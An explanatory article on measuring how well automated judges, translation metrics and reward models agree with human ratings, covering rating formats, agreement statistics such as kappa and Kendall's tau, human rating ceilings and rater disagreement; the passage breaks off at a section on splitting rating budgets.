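# How reliably automated judges and quality metrics rank AI-generated outputs, measured against human ratings

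## What automated judges and quality metrics are

An automated scorer is a program that rates the output of an AI system, or compares the outputs of two systems, in place of a person. Some scorers are one-line formulas, and others are large language models, the same kind of program that wrote the outputs. Developers use scorers to choose between versions of a model, and researchers use them to report progress. Both want the ranking that a panel of careful people would have produced, and they can find out how close a scorer came only by asking such a panel.

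Someone has to rate the quality of a translation, a picture or a piece of advice, because each can have many good versions and many more mediocre ones, with no answer key to tell them apart. Sums don't need rating because they are either right or wrong, and neither does code that a program can run against tests.

People can judge AI outputs, but slowly. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare AI-made work products, such as slide decks and spreadsheets, with those of human experts. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in all, about a working year for one person. The researchers also trained an automated grader, but they still recommend using the experts. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Translation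 costs less to evaluate. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) puts careful error marking by three annotators at roughly one dollar per segment, meaning a sentence or short passage. At that rate, testing twelve systems on 2,000 segments costs $24,000, and the developers pay again for the next version.

### How people rate

The oldest format is the fixed scale, on which a rater gives each output a number, perhaps from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. Speech researchers call the average of ratings on a 1-to-5 scale a mean opinion score. Translation researchers call their 0-to-100 version direct assessment. Scales are quick to use, but one rater may give a 70 to an output that another would give an 85. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, note that direct assessment scores vary so much that organisers have to collect more of them per system.

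Another approach is to mark errors. Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme for translation, a trained expert highlights each mistake, assigns it a category and labels it major or minor. A common formula subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one, so a passage with two major errors and one minor error scores −11. The score depends on length, so repeating the same passage doubles the penalty. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that MQM can cost about ten times as much per segment as direct assessment. In their own format, raters mark major and minor errors without categorizing them, then give a score from 0 to 100. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) identifies leaving out the categories as the main source of the format's savings. For longer pieces of work, researchers now often use a checklist. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, three experts mark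 each deliverable pass or fail on every criterion and write down why.

The last common format is a choice between two outputs. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They chose comparison because they saw no way to get thousands of strangers to grade by the same standard. Visitors who cannot decide can press "tie" or "both are bad".

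A pile of votes does not yet amount to a ranking. The usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every system a single strength *s* and ties the strengths to the votes by a formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Two systems of equal strength each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the stronger system a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Only differences in strength affect these probabilities, so Chiang and colleagues set one system's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it. The basic model does not account for ties. It also cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because it gives each system only one number.

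### The families of automated scorer

Word-overlap metrics score an output by how many words it shares with one or more reference texts written by people. The best known is BLEU, which was designed for translation. It calculates the fraction of the output's words that also appear in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. A repeated word counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference. The BLEU score is the geometric mean of the four fractions, multiplied by a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference.

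Suppose the reference is "The train was late because of heavy snow". The translation "A blizzard delayed our rail service" conveys the meaning well but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. Papineni (2002), BLEU's lead author, noted that this happens however fluent the sentence is. "The train was early because of heavy snow" gets the central fact wrong but has a BLEU score of 0.5, because the reference contains 7/8 of its single words, 5/7 of its two-word sequences, 3/6 of its three-word sequences and 1/5 of its four-word sequences. Developers usually pool the counts over a whole test set, which reduces the effect of such cases, but the score still depends on exact word matches. Later metrics such as BERTScore compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, so synonyms can count toward the score. However, a sentence and its negation can have very similar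 embeddings, as Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*.

Trained metrics learn from past human ratings. COMET predicts a human score from the source sentence, the translation and a reference. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, trained one version on direct assessments, one on MQM scores and one on the amount of editing people needed to repair each translation. Other versions work without the reference. Such metrics may fail to recognise outputs unlike those in their training data. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, gave one version a file of empty lines as an English–German translation. The file averaged 0.335 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.837 for a real system. It deserved 0 under the human rating guidelines, but COMET's training data probably contained no empty translations.

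Reward models do a similar job for chatbots. They take a prompt and a response and output one number, which *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes as a proxy for human preference. They are trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, labeled with the one people preferred. Training adjusts the model until the preferred responses tend to score higher, again using the Bradley–Terry formula, with the scores of two responses in place of the strengths of two systems. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is a language model with 72 billion parameters and one extra layer that turns its internal state into a score. A single reward, such as 3.2, has no meaning by itself because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, only the difference between two rewards predicts a preference.

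A language-model judge is a general model that somebody has asked for an opinion. A short judging prompt could run like this:

> Decide which of the two answers to the question below is more accurate and more helpful. Ignore their length and order. Give your reason in one sentence, then finish with A, B or TIE.

The developer adds a question, such as why the sky is blue, and two answers to the prompt. If answer A says that air scatters blue light more than red, and answer B says that the sky reflects the sea, the judge might return: "Answer A gives the physical cause, while answer B repeats a myth. A." A small program then reads the last letter. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used longer prompts of this sort in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*.

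A developer can quickly change a judge's criteria by editing its prompt, whereas a reward model's criteria come from its training data. *JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a drawback of that flexibility, which is that a judge's verdicts can shift with the wording of the prompt or the order of the answers. The distinction between judges and reward models has also blurred. *CAMEL* (2026) describes generative reward models, which cost more to run because they write out a judgement before stating a preference.

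The families appeared over about twenty years. BLEU came out in 2002 and ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries, in 2004. BERTScore and COMET followed in 2020, once researchers could build on pretrained language models. Reward models were developed separately, to train chatbots on human preferences. By 2023 chatbots were answering open-ended questions that had no reference text, so overlap metrics were of little use. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge and found that it matched human votes about as often as people matched each other. The use of language-model judges spread quickly after that.

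### One output or two, with or without a reference

Scoring outputs one at a time takes fewer judgments than comparing them in pairs. Ten systems answering 100 prompts produce 1,000 outputs to score, but 4,500 pairs to compare. Comparison can reveal small differences that a 1-to-10 scale hides. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to change more than comparison results when a developer switches to a different judge model.

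Researchers can turn separate scores into comparisons by checking which output scored higher, as *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) does. For direct comparisons, it runs each pair in both orders and averages the results, because judges tend to favour one position. Sun and colleagues tested several recent judges and found that separate scores and direct comparisons picked the same winner for 88.7% of pairs, so the format alone changed the result for about one pair in nine.

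A scorer can also rank outputs roughly correctly even when its scores are far too high or too low. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares model graders with teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects, marked out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 gave marks 41 points lower than the assistants on average, yet its marks had the highest correlation with theirs, 0.74. Claude Haiku 4.5's marks were only 6 points lower, but their correlation was 0.46. Opus is therefore the better choice for ranking the projects, but its scale needs correcting before its marks are compared with a fixed pass mark.

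With either format, the developer can give the judge a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends one for factual tasks, where the judge may lack the relevant facts. References help less as tasks become more open-ended, because even five cannot cover all the good answers. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) add in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* that references can contain errors, and that a metric then rewards outputs for repeating them.

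### From single verdicts to a ranking

Suppose systems A and B answer the same ten prompts. For each prompt, a human panel and a language-model judge each pick the better answer.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Wins for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | A | A | B | A | A | B | A | B | A | A | 7 |
| Judge | A | B | A | A | B | A | A | B | A | A | 7 |

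At the item level, which concerns single outputs or single comparisons, the judge does poorly, agreeing with the panel on six of ten prompts. Two raters who each picked A at random seven times in ten would agree on 5.8 on average, which is why researchers often report Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. At the system level, which concerns the order of whole systems after averaging, the judge matches the panel exactly, with both putting A first on seven wins. The judge's four errors cancelled out because two wrongly favored A and two wrongly favored B.

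So a claim that a scorer "agrees with humans" means little unless it is clear whether they agree on individual outputs or on whole systems. A developer choosing between two systems can tolerate mistakes on individual outputs if they cancel out, but a developer using the scorer to filter out bad answers one by one can't.

When there are more than two systems, the Bradley–Terry model combines the pairwise results into a strength score for each system, on a log-odds scale. If A beats B on seven prompts out of ten, A's strength is 0.85 above B's. If a third system, C, beats B on six out of ten, its strength is 0.41 above B's, and the model predicts that A would beat C 61% of the time, even if the two were never compared directly. This lets a leaderboard rank dozens of models when many pairs have few votes. Ten prompts are far too few in practice, because ten flips of a fair coin split 7–3 or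 wider about a third of the time. Chiang and colleagues therefore compute a confidence interval for each model and rank one above another only when their intervals do not overlap.

### Reliability and validity

If the judge evaluates the same ten pairs again and returns the same ten verdicts, its reliability, the degree to which a repeated measurement gives the same result, is perfect. But suppose the verdicts are stable because the judge always picks the longer answer, and A wrote the longer answer on seven prompts. Then the judge has little validity, because its verdicts measure length when they should measure quality. It ranked A first correctly only because A happened to be both better and wordier. If B's developers train it to write longer answers of the same quality, the judge will put B first. Testing on a thousand more prompts will only make this wrong ranking look more certain, because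 a larger sample averages out random error, or noise, but not systematic error, or bias.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a judge that is reliable but not valid to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed what the claim asserted, for example by turning a result that may hold in one river basin into one that holds in all of them. With the judges set to be about equally steady, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the style edits, as it should. But it changed after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim, a failure that a test of consistency alone would have missed.

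A better judge does not help if it is asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of AI agents working in teams. The judge had to flag any statement that conflicted with the facts, so when an agent reported a teammate's mistake, the judge counted the report as a hallucination (a false assertion). Three capable judges reproduced the result when researchers scored them the same way.

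Human panels have the same two problems. When Kocmi and colleagues repeated an MQM annotation of the same English–German translations, their professional annotators marked 0.53 errors per segment, while the original annotators had marked 3.37 using the same scheme.

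## What agreement statistics can show

A validation study runs an automated scorer on outputs that people have rated and summarizes the agreement between the two in one or two statistics. These statistics depend on the mix of outputs and systems as well as on the scorer, so two studies can report very different results for scorers of the same quality.

### Agreement on single verdicts

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

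κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement that chance would produce given how often each rater gives each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a human and a judge agree on 85% of comparisons, and each picks answer A 80% of the time. If they chose independently, they would both pick A on 64% of comparisons and both pick B on 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. Agreement is weaker on the rarer verdict, since the judge picks B in only 62.5% of the comparisons where the human does. If both raters had picked A half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

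Skewed verdicts raise chance agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) get this backwards in *Reliability without Validity*, where they attribute high chance agreement to balanced labels. They also report large gaps between raw agreement and kappa, such as 0.849 against 0.511 for one judge. With two verdicts used equally often, correcting for chance would lower 0.849 only to about 0.70. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because their raw agreement leaves out every comparison that people called a tie.

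Kappa stops being informative when the skew is extreme. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), annotators initially agreed on 49 of 50 preferences (98%) in a deliberately skewed test set. If one annotator had chosen A all 50 times and the other 49 times, chance agreement would also be 98%, and kappa would be 0. As alternatives, the paper reports PABAK, which sets chance agreement at 50% when there are two verdicts, and Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement falls as the skew grows. In the 85% example, PABAK is 0.70 and AC1 is 0.78, while kappa is 0.53.

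Researchers often label ranges of kappa. *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024) uses a common scheme in which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. These labels are conventions, and a developer can't tell from them whether a judge is good enough for a given job. They also don't correspond to fixed levels of raw agreement. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models agreed on 76% of 29 questions, which gave a kappa of 0.51, close to the kappa in the 85% example.

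Kappa in its basic form handles two raters and treats every disagreement alike. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, copes with missing ratings and can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores. It estimates the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between outputs, with the remainder coming from the raters. Studies report it for a single rating or for the average of several, and readers need to check which. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single human ratings had a modest reliability of 0.49 to 0.55, while the averaged ratings were acceptable. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the gain from averaging k ratings that each have reliability r:

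reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Three raters with a reliability of 0.5 each reach 0.75 together.

### Agreement on rankings

For whole systems the usual statistic is Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of systems and checks whether the scorer and the panel put them in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D are in opposite orders, then without ties

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

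Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so a scorer that misorders two pairs gets (34 − 2) / 36 = 0.89, and one that misorders six gets (30 − 6) / 36 = 0.67. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) compared five language-model judges with human votes on nine chatbots. Two judges reached 0.89 and two reached 0.67, a seemingly large gap that reflects a difference of only four pairs.

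Tau gives every misordered pair the same weight. Six misordered pairs could mean that the best system fell to seventh place, or that the scorer reversed the bottom four. Only the first would mislead a developer who wants to pick the best system. Pearson's correlation takes the distances between scores into account, but a single extreme point can dominate it. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) added one extreme point to a small invented data set and got a Pearson correlation of 0.99 and a tau of 0.82.

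Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the scorer orders correctly. Without ties, it carries the same information as tau and is easier to read. The two values above become 94% and 83%. It is also as coarse as tau. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) examined 21 metrics from the 2022 competition at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. On 14 English–German systems, the metrics had only 11 different pairwise accuracies, and five metrics shared the same one. Pairwise accuracy also gives full credit for a lucky guess between two nearly equal systems and none for an unlucky guess.

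Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy, which WMT adopted in 2024. It compares two p-values for each pair of systems, one from the human ratings and one from the metric. To compute a p-value, a program randomly swaps the two systems' scores, sentence by sentence, many times over. It then counts how often the shuffled lead of the first system is at least as large as the real one. A result near 0 is strong evidence that the first system is better, a result near 1 favours the second, and 0.5 means no detectable difference. The credit for the pair is

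1 − |p_human − p_metric|

and the metric's score is the average over all pairs. Suppose the human p-value is 0.45 and the metric's is 0.55. They point to different winners, but neither is real evidence of a difference, so the credit is 0.90 where ordinary pairwise accuracy would give 0. If the human value is 0.01 and the metric's is 0.40, the winner is the same and the credit drops from 1 to 0.61.

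Soft pairwise accuracy gave each of the 21 metrics a distinct score, and across six test sets it found 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics than ordinary pairwise accuracy did. However, it relies on p-values, which depend on sample size. A metric with less noise than the human panel therefore loses credit on close pairs of systems that the panel had too few ratings to tell apart.

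### Ties and grouping

Ties are common between single outputs, though rare between system averages. In WMT's 2022 English–German data, expert error marking gave two translations of the same sentence equal scores 53% of the time, mostly because neither contained an error. Deutsch and colleagues show that some versions of tau handle ties badly. Suppose experts give six translations penalties of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Metric X gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, while metric Y gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. X gets 14 of the 15 pairs right and Y gets only 9, because Y gives different scores to four equally good translations. Yet three versions of tau that WMT has used give Y 1.0 and X 0.78.

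Deutsch and colleagues count a correctly predicted tie as a correct pair, which gives X 93% and Y 60%. Some metrics output long decimals and almost never tie, so the researchers also treat small score differences as ties, choosing the cutoff that gives each metric its best accuracy. The choice of statistic can change which metric ranks first. One metric that prompts GPT-4 for a score came first of 18 under one version of tau, fifteenth under another and sixth under this accuracy measure. The cutoff does not always work on new data. For Chinese–English, the best value for 2021 failed in 2022, probably because the share of pairs that human raters tied had risen from 23% to 41%.

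Item-level correlations also depend on which outputs researchers compare. Some sentences are harder to translate than others, so a metric can correlate with human scores merely by tracking difficulty. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, demonstrate this with a dummy metric that reads only the source sentence. On English–German data from 2024, its correlation with human scores pooled over all sentences was 0.26, ahead of BLEU at 0.15. Among translations of the same sentence, its correlation was 0 because it gave them all the same score. They propose correlating the differences between translations of the same sentence instead. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) similarly warns that judges picking the best of several answers to one prompt can show strong pooled agreement but rank the answers within each set poorly.

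### Why a judge can be poor on items and good on systems

Suppose system A truly beats system B on 60% of prompts, and a judge flips 30% of the correct verdicts at random. A keeps 70% of its wins and gains 30% of B's, so its measured win rate is 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.54. The judge is mediocre on single items, with 70% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.39, but it still ranks A ahead of B. Random flips move a win rate towards 0.5 but not past it, as long as the judge flips fewer than half the verdicts. Because A's margin over an even split shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04, establishing its lead takes about 600 verdicts instead of about 100.

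Suppose the judge is also biased against A, perhaps because B's answers are longer, and this lowers A's rate by a further 0.05. The measured rate is then 0.49, so B ranks above A.

| Judge's errors | Measured win rate for A | 95% interval with 100 verdicts | 95% interval with 40,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips only | 0.54 | 0.44 to 0.64 | 0.535 to 0.545 |
| Random flips and bias against A | 0.49 | 0.39 to 0.59 | 0.485 to 0.495 |

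Increasing the biased judge's verdicts from 100 to 40,000 turns an uncertain order into a firmly established wrong one. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* adds a parameter for each judge's reliability to the Bradley–Terry model. This gives a noisy judge less weight, but by itself it cannot remove a bias towards one system. Asking the same judge again also helps little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one small model's accuracy rose only from 0.463 with one vote per item to 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five, because its errors tended to recur.

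Random errors can also reverse a ranking if they affect some systems more than others. Say two systems face a common opponent and truly win 65% and 60% of the time. If the judge flips 30% of the verdicts on the better system and 10% of those on the other, the measured win rates are 56% and 58%. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) point out in *JuStRank* that item-level accuracy ignores which systems the errors affect. They defined a judge's bias towards a system as the average difference between the win rates that the judge and people gave it. Across 48 combinations of model and scoring method, judges whose bias varied more between systems tended to rank the systems less accurately, with a correlation of −0.56 between that variation and tau. Some judges also exaggerated the differences between systems. Where people preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, one judge tended to prefer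 it more than 90% of the time. This kind of error preserves the ranking and makes real differences easier to detect.

Han and Kim's data contain cases of both kinds. They repeatedly drew 25, 50 or 100 verdicts for each pair of systems and checked whether each sample gave the same winner as the full set of human votes. Two judges reliably matched that winner with 25 verdicts on 22 of 23 pairs, though one of them had an item-level kappa of 0.27. Human votes needed samples of 50 or more on eight of the pairs. Another judge failed on 16 pairs at every size tested, because its win rate was on the wrong side of 0.5 or too close to it. Tau alone could not have shown which kind of error was present, because with only nine systems, every judge's tau fell within the range that randomly placed errors would produce.

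Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) work out the worst case in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If a judge is right about a share r of each system's outputs, its errors could all raise one system's score by 1 − r and all lower another's by the same amount. Agreement therefore guarantees the correct order only when the true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 percentage points for a judge with 85% agreement. Errors usually cancel in part, so most judges will do better than this.

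A judge that is weaker than the models it grades can rank them in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models against its own answers. If model X gets those 80 and 5 others right, while model Y gets those 80 and 15 others right, X matches the judge on 95 questions, including 15 that both get wrong. Y matches it on only 85, so the worse model ranks first. Real models do not fit this pattern exactly. When Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3 70B judge ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed.

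### The ceiling that human ratings impose

These calculations assume the human verdicts are correct, but people make errors too. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of comparisons and a human on 80%, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (72%) and when both are wrong (2%), for a total of 74%. A perfect judge would agree with the human only 80% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that when labels are imperfect, a judge's measured error rates reflect its agreement with the annotator. Researchers who know how often the annotators err can correct for this if they assume the judge's errors are independent of the annotators'. Errors they share, such as those caused by a common preference for confident answers, raise agreement without raising accuracy.

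For correlations the limit has a simple form, which *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) takes from classical measurement theory. Treat each human score as true quality plus random error. The panel's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from true quality, and

maximum correlation = √reliability

If the panel's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, a scorer that reproduced true quality exactly would correlate with them at only 0.71, so a scorer with a correlation of 0.6 would be close to the limit.

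One way to estimate the reliability of human ratings is to split the raters into random halves, correlate the halves' averages and adjust the result to the full panel with the Spearman–Brown formula. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) did this for ratings of how safe places look in images. The halves correlated at 0.356, which implies a reliability of 0.525 for the full panel and a ceiling a little above 0.7 on a scorer's correlation with the panel's averages. The automated scorer's correlation of 0.26 was about a third of that ceiling. By the paper's estimates, the ceiling rises from 0.37 with one rating per image to 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

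Agreement between two people usually underestimates this ceiling, according to *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026), because both people's scores contain the full noise of a single rater, while a panel's average contains less. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.715 between a judge and the mean of 16 experts, and compares it with an average of 0.158 between pairs of experts. A fairer comparison is with the correlation between one expert and the average of the others. Its expected value is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, or roughly 0.34, while a perfect judge would reach about 0.87. The judge still agrees with the panel better than a typical expert does, but by a smaller margin than the published comparison suggests.

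An automated scorer can also outperform a single human rater and still make many errors. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a single trained rater of spoken fluency had a correlation of 0.62 with the consensus of 80 raters, against a theoretical maximum of 0.99. None of these ceilings accounts for errors that the whole panel shares. If every rater prefers longer answers, reliability is high, and a scorer that also gives longer answers higher scores will appear more accurate.

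Agreement depends as much on how widely the outputs vary in quality as on how careful the raters are. Suppose true quality and human error each have a standard deviation of 10 points. Reliability is then 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5. If researchers keep only the outputs of the best systems, and the standard deviation of true quality falls to 5, reliability falls to 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2 and the ceiling on a judge's correlation with the ratings falls from 0.71 to 0.45. The correlation for a judge as noisy as the panel would drop from 0.5 to 0.2, even though the judge had not become any less accurate. In the managerial study, the judge was within one point of the experts' mean on most items, but both gave scores so near the top of the scale that little variance remained for a rank correlation. Outliers have the opposite effect. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) cites earlier work showing that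 Pearson correlations are highly sensitive to outlying systems, so one terrible translation system in the test can make a metric look good at separating the rest.

### Separating consistency from agreement with people

A low correlation can mean that a judge is erratic, or that it steadily measures something other than what people value. Item response theory, which test designers use to separate a student's ability from the properties of the exam questions, offers a way to tell the two apart. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied it to judges that rate outputs on a scale. Each judge rated the same outputs under four versions of its prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. The statistical model gives each output a single underlying quality θ, whichever prompt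 the judge received, and assumes that

P(rating of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(θ − β_k))

This is the Bradley–Terry curve with a threshold in place of an opponent. The threshold β_k is the quality at which the judge gives a score of k or higher half the time, and α measures how sharply the judge separates outputs near that threshold. Suppose the threshold for a 4 is 0.5. An output of quality 1.5 then gets at least a 4 88% of the time if α is 2, but only 62% of the time if α is 0.5. Fitting α and the thresholds separately for each prompt shows how much trivial changes in wording alter the ratings.

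The first phase of the test needs no human ratings. Choi and colleagues measure how tightly outputs with the same rating cluster in estimated quality, and require this tightness to vary by no more than 10% between prompts. They also require at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality to come from differences between outputs rather than estimation error. None of the seven models passed every criterion. The image judges all failed the first requirement, with variation of 16% to 132%, but easily met the second. Choi and colleagues infer that these judges order images reliably under a fixed prompt but are sensitive to the prompt's wording.

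The second phase compares a judge's quality estimates with estimates from human ratings. For the coherence of summaries, the judges' estimates rose with the human scores but at a different rate, which suggests that the judges were measuring the same quality on a different scale. For the visual quality of edited images, the judges' estimates sometimes levelled off or fell as the human scores rose, a mismatch that rescaling cannot correct.

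One of the second-phase measures compares only the overall distributions of estimated quality. A judge could match the human distribution perfectly while giving its highest ratings to the outputs people liked least, so this measure needs to be paired with a correlation. Passing the first phase also does not mean that θ measures an output's true quality, because a judge that always rewarded length could pass.

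## Studies of human raters

People who rate AI outputs disagree with one another, and often with their own earlier answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of the comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had first called one slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the strong preferences.

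Suppose a rater has a settled preference on every pair of answers but picks the other answer 20% of the time, at random. If shown each pair twice, the rater will make the same choice both times on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. Two raters with the same preferences and error rate would also agree on only 68% of pairs.

### Agreement by task

People tend to agree most when the question is narrow. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 88.9% of the time on whether a chatbot's response committed a specific violation, for a kappa of 0.76. Choosing the better of two long research reports is harder. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them picked the same report 71.4% of the time. A version of kappa for several raters was 0.43 overall. It was 0.50 for law and regulation,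 where readers can verify more of the content, and 0.35 for the arts.

Agreement on new research ideas is lower still. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people gave the same verdict on 44% of comparisons, with ties allowed. Choosing randomly among the three options would give about 33%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists published agreement figures for many kinds of writing, including a kappa of 0.36 for spotting intended sarcasm and an average of 0.17 across 48 studies of reviewers assessing manuscripts.

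The same raters can agree more closely on one quality than on another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts who rated emotional-support replies had a weighted kappa of 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsement.

The nine annotators' ratings in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. High correlations are easier to reach when the outputs vary widely in quality.

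### Professionals and crowd workers

Trained and general readers can differ both in which writing they prefer and in how much they agree with one another. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short literary excerpts in which trained writers and three AI models imitated well-known authors. The judges were 28 readers from creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the published odds ratios imply that the trained readers preferred the AI's writing in about 27% of comparisons and the general readers in about 57%. Agreement on writing quality, measured by kappa, was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers.

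After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI's writing, at 58% and 70%. The trained readers had written the human excerpts. None judged their own, but they may have shared a style with the writers they first preferred.

Crowd workers, whom researchers recruit online for short paid tasks, can also use a scale differently from experts. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), the median weighted kappa between crowd workers and experts was 0.33. The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 components of empathy, and hiring more crowd workers would not remove this bias.

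Translation provides a direct test of whether the choice of raters changes a ranking. *Experts, Errors, and Context* used ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs from WMT's 2020 competition. Human translators wrote three of the English–German sets and two of the Chinese–English ones. Professional translators marked errors under MQM, with three rating each segment. Crowd workers and other professionals rated the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6. The table shows how many pairs of systems each method put in the same order as the MQM scores, based on the published averages.

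| Method | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT ratings | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professionals, 0–6 scale | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45, with one tie |

For Chinese–English, the crowd workers' original ratings matched the professionals' ranking no better than chance. Crowd workers ranked one human translation last of nine, while it ranked second of ten under MQM. For English–German, where WMT's raters were researchers and translators, the largest change was for a human translation that deliberately paraphrased as freely as possible. It ranked last of ten under WMT's standardised scores but third under MQM, ahead of every machine translation. The study suggests that crowd workers may prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate.

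Professionals using the simple scale nearly reproduced the MQM order, which suggests that the raters' expertise mattered more than whether they marked errors. The comparison is imperfect, though, because each segment had three professional ratings but only one crowd rating on the 0–6 scale, and WMT's Chinese–English raters compared each translation with a reference instead of the source.

Professionals differ in severity too. The strictest of the six Chinese–English raters gave penalties 26% above the average, and the most lenient 29% below it. This had little effect on the ranking because each rater judged all ten systems' versions of the same documents, so a strict rater penalised every system more heavily. Even so, the researchers estimate that reaching an expected Kendall's tau of 0.9 with the full results requires 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English.

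### Splitting a budget between items and raters

A researcher collecting 1,000 ratings could get one rating on each of 1,000 items, or twenty on each of 50. In *Forest vs Tree*, a study from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to compare such splits. The simulated models assign labels such as "toxic" or "not toxic", and human labels serve as the reference.

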